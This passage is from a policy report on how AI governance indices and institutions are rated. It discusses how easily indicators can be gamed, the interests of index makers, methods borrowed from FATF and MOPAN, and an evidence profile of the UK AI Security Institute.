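How badly this affects an indicator depends largely on how easily a government can satisfy it without doing the underlying work. A government can publish an AI strategy in a few months with a handful of officials. Inspecting companies takes trained staff every year, and some companies will complain to ministers.

| Cheap to satisfy | Costly counterpart | How to inflate the costly one |
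|---|---|---|
| Publish an AI strategy | Spend new money on carrying it out | Relabel existing spending |
| Name a regulator | Inspect companies | Make many short visits to small firms |
| Write fines into a law | Impose fines that courts uphold | Pursue only easy cases |
| Announce tests of AI models | Get faults fixed and test again | Report many trivial faults |

The last column matters because even indicators that take a lot of effort to satisfy can be gamed, though less easily. For example, a safety institute judged by the share of reported faults that developers fix might stop reporting those that are hard to fix.

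Indicators that governments can easily satisfy are already close to useless for telling countries apart. In a foreword to Adams and colleagues' latest Global Index on Responsible AI, Vilas Dhar, who heads a charitable foundation, notes that 126 of the 135 governments show some commitment to responsible AI. A commitment therefore distinguishes a country from only nine others. Just 28 have independent oversight bodies. Dhar worries that once almost every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn it into protection may fade. He also blames funders like himself, who tend to prefer literacy campaigns and conferences because these are easy to measure and few people object to them.

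Business regulation has a similar gap. The 50 economies in the first Business Ready report averaged 65.5 out of 100 for their rules and 49.7 for the public services that help firms comply with them. The two scales may not be strictly comparable, but the World Bank's *B-READY 2025 report* (2025) found that rules scored higher than services in every region and income group.

### Who makes the AI ratings

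Most makers of AI governance ratings have some stake in the results, through their country, their funders or the cause they work for.

Chinese institutions have produced two of the indices. The first AGILE Index, published in 2024, came from two research centres, one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. It placed China second among 14 countries, behind the United States (Global Times, *Chinese researchers release AI governance index, with China ranking in first echelon*, 2024). Four Chinese institutions produced the 2025 edition (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, 2025). The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* names Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea among its top performers. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance produced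 the second index, which in 2026 gave the United States 77.5 points, China 71.4 and the average country 39.3.

| Rating | Maker and known funders | Where the maker's country, members or cause stands |
|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index, first edition | Two Chinese research centres | China 2nd of 14 |
| Fudan index, 2026 | A centre at Fudan University, Shanghai | China 2nd |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | A South African centre, with money from Canada, the British foreign ministry and the Inter-American Development Bank | South Africa 77th and the United Kingdom 7th of 135 |
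| OECD.AI Index, 2026 | The OECD, which its member governments fund | Measures how members carry out the OECD's own recommendation |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, 2025 | Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit that promotes such values | The cause is the standard of measurement |
| Rost's ratings of six arrangements | Tony Rost, who directs an institute on governing superintelligence | Suggests that governance strains as AI grows more capable, his institute's concern |

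A rater's interest in the result is a reason to check the rating, but it isn't evidence that the rating is wrong. China ranks high in the Chinese indices and only 42nd in the Global Index, but this gap isn't necessarily due to favouritism. The United States also ranks much lower in the Global Index than in the Chinese indices, and both countries do well in indices that give credit for a large AI industry, whoever makes them.

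Self-interest does not easily explain South Africa's position, since the makers chose a method that put their own country near the bottom of its rank interval. The UK, a funder, had a narrow interval, so most reasonable methods would have ranked it high anyway.

A rater's interests can also affect a rating through the choice of what to count, even if nobody alters a score. The Fudan index gives credit for releasing open-weight models, for models that work in many languages, and for helping poorer countries build digital infrastructure. Chinese companies release many open-weight models, so counting them probably helps China. But open-weight models also matter a great deal to countries that can't afford to build their own. Global Times reported that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa scored slightly higher than rich countries on "effectiveness" in the first AGILE Index, mainly because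 of public trust, awareness and inclusiveness. People may trust AI because it is well governed, or because their newspapers rarely report its failures.

The Global Index reflects choices of this kind too. Its human rights approach and its data on democracy lower the scores of authoritarian states, and Canada and Britain, which help fund it, support those values. But the case for including such data doesn't depend on who funds the index. Readers who reject that case should distrust the ranking because of the data it includes, not because of its funders.

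The World Bank had a more direct conflict of interest because it sold advice to the governments it scored. Outside experts who reviewed the Doing Business method said the Bank should not do both, BusinessWorld reported. Any consultancy that ranks governments on AI faces a version of this problem, since those governments are also possible clients. But the evidence against the Bank's managers came from emails, meeting records and interviews, and China's rank alone would not have proved anything against them.

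### Why rank anyone at all?

A ranking can draw press and government attention to a dull subject. Between 2010 and 2017 Doing Business had more media mentions than its seven closest rivals combined. In February 2008 Albania's government asked the Bank to review a draft law protecting investors, and enacted it a month later. Norman Loayza, a Bank official, acknowledged that the rankings had invited political pressure but said they had also helped prompt nearly 4,000 reforms, according to Inquirer's *World Bank set to launch more robust, transparent business climate rankings*. Many of those reforms would presumably have happened anyway, and the evidence from 2006 suggests a modest effect, though few policy reports have had as much.

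Rankings also help people who want a government to act. Officials can use a poor rank to argue for a larger budget, and opposition parties can use it to embarrass ministers. An AI regulator short of inspectors might persuade the finance ministry more easily by showing that its country ranks last in the region on inspections than by describing its workload.

Nobody appears to have shown yet that an AI governance ranking changed a budget or a law. Any one of these rankings may have less influence, good or bad, than Doing Business did, because none dominates the field and a government can quote whichever one suits it. In July 2026, China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) reported the Fudan result, while the Global Index ranked China 42nd.

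If an AI index became as prominent as Doing Business, its choice of indicators would matter much more than it does now. Governments that wanted to climb an index based on strategies and designated bodies would publish strategies and designate bodies, but they would have to hire inspectors to climb one based on inspections and repaired faults. Some would probably do so just to rank above a neighbouring country.

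## What evidence would make a rating trustworthy?

If an AI governance index became as famous as Doing Business, governments would work hard to improve their rankings, and some would pressure its makers. It would be better to settle what counts as good evidence before that happens. This reference proposes the standard below, which no published rating of AI governance institutions appears to meet in full.

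### A proposed standard

- Raters should state which quality they measure (strength, influence or effectiveness) and for which kind of institution, because a question that suits a regulator may make no sense for a testing laboratory.
- They should publish their indicators and scoring rules before they gather evidence, because afterwards they can pick, even without meaning to, the rules that give the result they expected.
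- Several people with different backgrounds should rate each institution independently and publish how far they agreed, because nobody can spot one rater's habits until someone else rates the same thing.
- Raters should publish a rank interval for each institution and refuse to order two institutions whose intervals overlap, because the order could change with the method.
- They should write a dossier on the counterfactual for any claim of influence or effectiveness, because both words imply a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.
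- They should make dated predictions that can fail, because a rating that fits anything that happens next tells readers nothing.
- They should disclose who pays them, what they sell to those they rate and which result would suit them, because readers can't look for a bias they don't know about.
- They should open their evidence, marks and calculations to an outside auditor, because the World Bank's altered marks for China would have passed any check of the arithmetic.

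The rule on overlapping intervals is deliberately cautious. Suppose three defensible methods rank institution A 1st, 3rd and 5th, and institution B 2nd, 4th and 6th. Their intervals, 1 to 5 and 2 to 6, overlap even though A ranks ahead of B under every method. Raters could reasonably make an exception for such a pair if they publish the comparison under each method.

For each important decision that an institution may have changed, a short dossier would set out what the decision-maker was planning beforehand, the most likely other causes, and the evidence for each. If a developer delayed a model, the other causes might include its own safety tests or a shortage of computing power. The dossier should end with a range for the institution's effect. If the raters think there was a 30 to 80 percent chance that the developer would have delayed anyway, they would estimate that the institution raised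 the chance of a delay by 20 to 70 percentage points.

Rost came closer to this standard than most. He decided how to select his cases before assessing them, published the evidence behind each rating, and described findings that would contradict his conclusions. One such finding would be an arrangement for very capable AI in which forcing companies to disclose more was enough to restore proper oversight. But he set no date for checking for them and had no second rater.

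### A ladder of claims

The evidence a rater needs depends on the claim. A rater can confirm in an afternoon that a regulator can issue fines, but showing that the fines reduced fraud might take years. The table gives the minimum evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It has these powers and resources | Laws and agreements in force on a stated date; audited accounts | Counting powers that are only in a draft law |
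| It uses them | A dated list of tests, inspections or decisions, and how many it could have carried out | Giving a count without a total to compare it with |
| It uses them well | Independent repeats of a sample of its work, or a trial with planted faults | Treating staff numbers or reputation as proof |
| It changed this decision | A record or witness that would probably not exist if the institution had made no difference, and a search for other causes | Accepting a company's thanks |
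| It regularly changes decisions | Every case, or a random sample, with the share that changed | Generalising from cases that the institution or a company chose |
| It reduced this harm | An estimate of the harm that allows for unrecorded cases, and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise | Reading a lower count as success |

Engineers could hide 20 known weaknesses in a model and ask a safety institute to test it. If the testers found 15, raters could estimate that they catch between half and nine tenths of similar weaknesses. This would measure the quality of the work better than a count of tests, which can include very low-budget ones. The UK AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Raters should therefore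 record how much computing power each test used.

An institution can meet a later claim without meeting an earlier one. A regulator that companies fear, for example, may change many of their decisions without ever using its powers. But raters shouldn't treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. If they can establish only that an institution uses its powers, they should claim only that.

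### Rating laws and results separately

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has treated two of these claims separately for more than a decade. FATF (2013) describes its evaluations as peer reviews, in which people from several member countries assess another country.

FATF (2022) asks assessors for two sets of ratings in its fifth round of evaluations. They rate a country's technical compliance with each FATF recommendation on a four-point scale from "non-compliant" to "compliant", based on whether it has the required laws, authorities and powers. They also rate effectiveness from "low" to "high" on each of 11 outcomes, such as the confiscation of criminals' money, based on how far the country achieves it. For fines, for example, assessors check whether the law allows a suitable range of penalties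 when they rate compliance, and whether the penalties that authorities actually impose deter others when they rate effectiveness.

FATF's assessors get much better evidence than most makers of AI indices. According to *Mutual Evaluations*, the country first supplies information about how well its system works, and the assessors then visit. The country can comment on their draft and meet them face to face, and independent reviewers also read the draft, but only the assessors decide which ratings to propose. They then present the report at a meeting of FATF's members.

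Several of FATF's rules would suit AI governance. FATF's assessors ignore any law that wasn't in force by the end of their visit, whereas the Global Index on Responsible AI gives a point for a draft. Assessors may not base a rating on the number of problems they find, since one serious gap can matter more than several trivial ones. FATF also warns them that a lot of activity does not always bring a country closer to the intended outcome, and that statistics from different countries are hard to compare.

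The country must show that its system works, and if it supplies no evidence, the assessors must conclude that it doesn't. This rule is harsh but workable because the assessors visit and can ask for what they need. People who rate AI institutions from public documents should be more careful with such a rule, since a safety institute may have good reasons to keep its best evidence secret.

FATF's separate ratings show a gap between technical compliance and effectiveness. According to the trade publication CoinGeek, FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory technical compliance, up from 36 percent in 2012, but only 21 percent had satisfactory effectiveness. FATF partly credited its own evaluations for the rise in compliance. As happened with Doing Business, countries may have found it easier to pass laws than to get results, which here means catching money launderers.

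FATF's effectiveness ratings still fall short of measuring effectiveness as this report defines it, because FATF assesses how far a country achieves the outcomes without asking what would have happened anyway. A country with little organised crime could get a good rating whatever its police did, and FATF accepts that a country with weak laws can get good results because its risk is low. Critics such as the researcher Ronald Pol also object that many of the outcomes are really activities. The objection has some merit, because one of the 11 outcomes is largely about whether supervisors supervise banks appropriately.

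The ratings also rest on one team's judgement, so it is unclear whether another team would have reached the same ones. Having a second team rate three of the 11 outcomes from the same evidence would test this with little extra work. Peer reviewers may also be lenient toward a country whose officials could later assess theirs. FATF rates whole national systems, not single institutions, so its method would apply more naturally to a country's AI regulation than to one safety institute.

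### Rating one organisation at a time

The Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN) is a group of governments that rate individual organisations they fund, such as UN agencies and development banks. Its assessors read documents, interview people and run surveys, and an assessment usually takes 12 to 15 months. They use 12 main indicators, eight on how the organisation works and four on the results it achieves.

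In 2026 MOPAN began using a new version of its method, and three of the changes are relevant to AI. One is that MOPAN no longer assumes a strong organisation will produce strong results. Raters of AI governance institutions should drop this assumption too, because they often measure how strong an institution is and report that as its effectiveness.

MOPAN now rates an organisation only on matters within its influence. It would not mark down an agency for its donors' bad behaviour if the agency had done what it reasonably could about the problem. By the same rule, the UK AI Security Institute would not be marked down for its 17 days without new American models. That would be fair to the institute's managers, but a minister who wants to know whether the tests will go ahead next year needs a rating that reflects the interruption. Raters should therefore report the institute's conduct and its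 circumstances separately. MOPAN describes circumstances but doesn't rate them, so it also doesn't rate the governments behind it on how they fund the organisations they assess.

The third change is that MOPAN's assessors no longer score each element separately. They used to score 223 elements. The new version has 207, which guide their judgement on broader questions. This should reduce box-ticking, but it will make it harder for outsiders to find out exactly why two assessors disagreed. MOPAN could offset this loss by publishing how often assessors disagree.

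Before rating an organisation's results, MOPAN's assessors now check whether its own evaluations are independent, good enough and broad enough to use, a practice worth copying immediately. Assessors of an AI safety institute would want to see an evaluation of how often developers fix the weaknesses the institute reports.

A common set of indicators can disadvantage one kind of organisation. In MOPAN's assessments from 2015 to 2018, humanitarian organisations scored significantly lower than others on five indicators, including planning and the sustainability of results. They may have performed worse, or the indicators may have suited ten-year road projects better than food deliveries after an earthquake. MOPAN has since added special indicators for humanitarian organisations and for financial institutions. A rating of AI governance institutions would likewise need special indicators for regulators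 and for testing laboratories.

Another criticism is that assessing organisations one by one misses how well they work together. This would be a serious gap for AI, because a safety institute's warning may prevent nothing unless a developer, a regulator or the police act on it.

Hall and Lindoso (2016), who argue for more robust ways to measure the effectiveness of international bodies, point out that assessments both inform donors' strategies and help the organisations improve. These uses can conflict, because an organisation that expects to lose funding over a bad result has a reason to hide the failures it could learn from. Separating the two uses would help. For instance, assessors could discuss failures privately with the institution a year before publishing ratings.

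### Figures from regulators' own files

Regulators could make much of this evidence easier to gather by publishing operating data. Banks already have to report standard figures on their capital under the international Basel accords, and AI regulators could report on their own work in a similar way.

| Figure | How to calculate it | What else readers need |
|---|---|---|
| Time to investigate | Share of complaints resolved within 90 days | The number still open |
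| Enforcement ratio | Formal actions ÷ confirmed violations | An outside check for violations the regulator missed |
| Staffing | Inspectors ÷ organisations that the rules cover | A count of those organisations |
| Delay in guidance | Days from a new rule to the guidance on it | Whether companies found the guidance usable |

A rating's measures need careful definitions. Suppose a regulator receives ten complaints, settles six easy ones in 20 days each and leaves four open for 300 days. It could truthfully report that its closed cases took an average of 20 days. The share of all complaints resolved within 90 days, 60 percent, is more informative because it also counts the four still open.

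An enforcement ratio can be even more misleading. In New York, state auditors found 17 potential violations of the hiring law where the city's department had found one. If the department had taken action on that one, its enforcement ratio would have been 100 percent by its own count and about 6 percent by the auditors'. So an outside body needs to repeat a random sample of the regulator's checks each year. Even then, these figures support only claims about whether and how well a regulator uses its powers.

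### Predictions that can fail

In *State of AI Governance, 2025*, the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, judged how 11 of its own predictions for 2025 had turned out, each made with a stated level of confidence (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026).

| Stated confidence | Accurate | Partly accurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The confident predictions did worse than the others. With only 11 cases, this could easily be chance, but the team might have taken it as a reason for caution. Instead, it made 9 of its 15 predictions for 2026 with high confidence.

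The failed prediction is the most useful because it was specific enough to be proved wrong. Goswami and colleagues had expected that a government scheme to give Indian developers cheap computing power would go underused. By the time of the report, the scheme offered 38,000 processors and had more than 300 users, and they stated plainly that their prediction had been wrong.

Vaguer predictions are harder to grade. The team predicted that limits on training computation would stop being relevant as triggers for regulation. The United States dropped its limit but the EU kept its own. The team called the prediction partly accurate, though a stricter judge might have called it wrong. For 2026 the team predicts continued pressure to weaken the EU's AI Act, which would probably come true in any year. Someone outside the team should grade the predictions, using criteria the team wrote down in advance.

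Goswami and colleagues also score the United States, the EU, China and India from 0 to 10 on criteria such as the state's capacity to govern AI. Their predictions don't follow from those scores, so accurate predictions would show that the team understands AI policy, but not that the scores are valid. To test a score, the raters would have to derive a prediction from it, such as that a country with a higher capacity score will complete more inspections in the next two years.

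Probabilities make the grading more exact. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A rater who gives 80 percent to five events, of which three happen, scores

(3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 5 = 0.28

and would have done slightly better by saying 50 percent every time.

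A test of this kind could have been useful in Britain. At the end of March 2026, DSIT listed ten principal risks to its work, but did not include the risk that the AI Security Institute might lose access to new models. The institute lost that access about six months later. A rater who thinks its access is still fragile could now estimate the probability of another interruption of at least a week before the end of 2027.

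### A profile of the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute can serve as a test case for the standard. An institution's profile should follow from its purpose, and the institute says on its website that it works with others "to affect how AI is developed and to shape global policymaking". It therefore claims influence over both developers and governments, and its profile needs a row for each.

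| Part of the profile | What the evidence shows | Cell today | What would complete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | It can't make a developer share, change or delay a model | Filled | – |
| Money and staff | £240 million in a four-year budget, £120 million more promised, over 100 technical staff | Filled | – |
| Access to models | Agreements with the major developers; 17 days without new American models | Partly filled | Days of access before each release |
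| Use of that access | More than 30 models tested | Partly filled | A list of major releases, tested and untested |
| Quality of tests | Other institutes use its testing software | Empty | A trial with planted faults |
| Influence on developers | Some documented repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly filled | Numbers of weaknesses reported and fixed |
| Influence on the British government | The prime minister quoted its letter | Partly filled | Drafts of his statement |
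| Influence abroad | Similar bodies in ten other countries | Partly filled | Those countries' planning papers |
| Reduction in harm | No public estimate | Empty | Incident data and a counterfactual |

The row on testing is only partly filled because outsiders can't check the results for each model. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of test results, according to the trade association techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Combining them protects companies' secrets and may be a condition of access. An auditor with security clearance could read the results for each model and publish a judgement on them.

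Ministers make larger claims about developers than the public evidence supports. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer published in Hansard that the institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. If that is true, the institute regularly changes developers' decisions. But he gave no number, dates or examples, and the developers might have found some of the vulnerabilities themselves. The few fixes that the two companies have described in detail are better evidence for the narrower claim that the institute changed particular decisions.

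The claim of influence abroad has a similar weakness. In the same month, another minister told Parliament that countries had created institutes "in UK AISI's image", according to Hansard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that Britain often helped to set them up, which makes some influence likely. But those governments might have founded some kind of institute anyway.

Harm is the hardest cell to fill, partly because attackers have alternatives. The institute has found that leading open-weight models are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer strengthens a closed model's safeguards after the institute's tests, an attacker who can use an open model may be set back by only those few months. The institute may also lack the data it needs. When Narayan was asked how it receives systematic reports of AI incidents in critical infrastructure, he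 described cooperation with companies but named no reporting system.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from the institute, the companies it tests or its parent department, DSIT, which calls it the world's leading government capability of its kind. The government's expert advice on AI also overlaps with the institute. Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This gives the institute a direct route to the prime minister, which may make it more influential, but a survey of officials about the institute's usefulness could include the views of its own staff.

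The profile has no total score. Counting the filled cells would reintroduce one, and it would give knowing the size of the budget the same weight as knowing whether anyone was safer.

### Objections to the standard

An assessment that took 12 to 15 months, as MOPAN's do, would be out of date on publication, because developers release several models in that time. Raters could instead update facts about access, staff and tests every month and spend longer on a handful of decisions each year. A close study of one company need not cost much. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's time, and one percent of the British institute's budget, about £600,000 a year, would probably pay for several studies of that size.

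For a new regulator with five staff, the full standard would be excessive. Raters should claim only that the regulator has certain powers and uses them, which needs much less evidence. Some decisions will have to go ahead before any good rating is ready.

A total score out of 100 wouldn't tell a finance minister what another £10 million would achieve. An estimate of that would be far more useful for setting a budget, even with a wide range. If the minister still wants a total, officials could ask for the minister's own weights, apply them to the profile for that decision and show how the result changes under other weights. They shouldn't publish the result as a ranking, because nobody else chose those weights. FATF gives no total score, and countries still change their laws in response to its evaluations.

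The objection that detailed case studies would serve better is mostly right, at least for safety institutes. There are too few institutes and developers for statistics to show much, so the standard relies on case studies, including the dossier on the counterfactual. FATF's and MOPAN's assessors also reach their ratings by judging particular evidence in context.

But case studies can mislead as badly as scores if someone with a stake in the rating chooses the cases. A safety institute would naturally suggest a release it delayed, and a developer would suggest a fault it fixed within a day. Raters should write down a rule for choosing cases before they see the results, such as studying every weakness above a certain severity or ten chosen at random, and ask the same questions about each. If only three of the ten led to a repair, the profile should include that number alongside the three successes.
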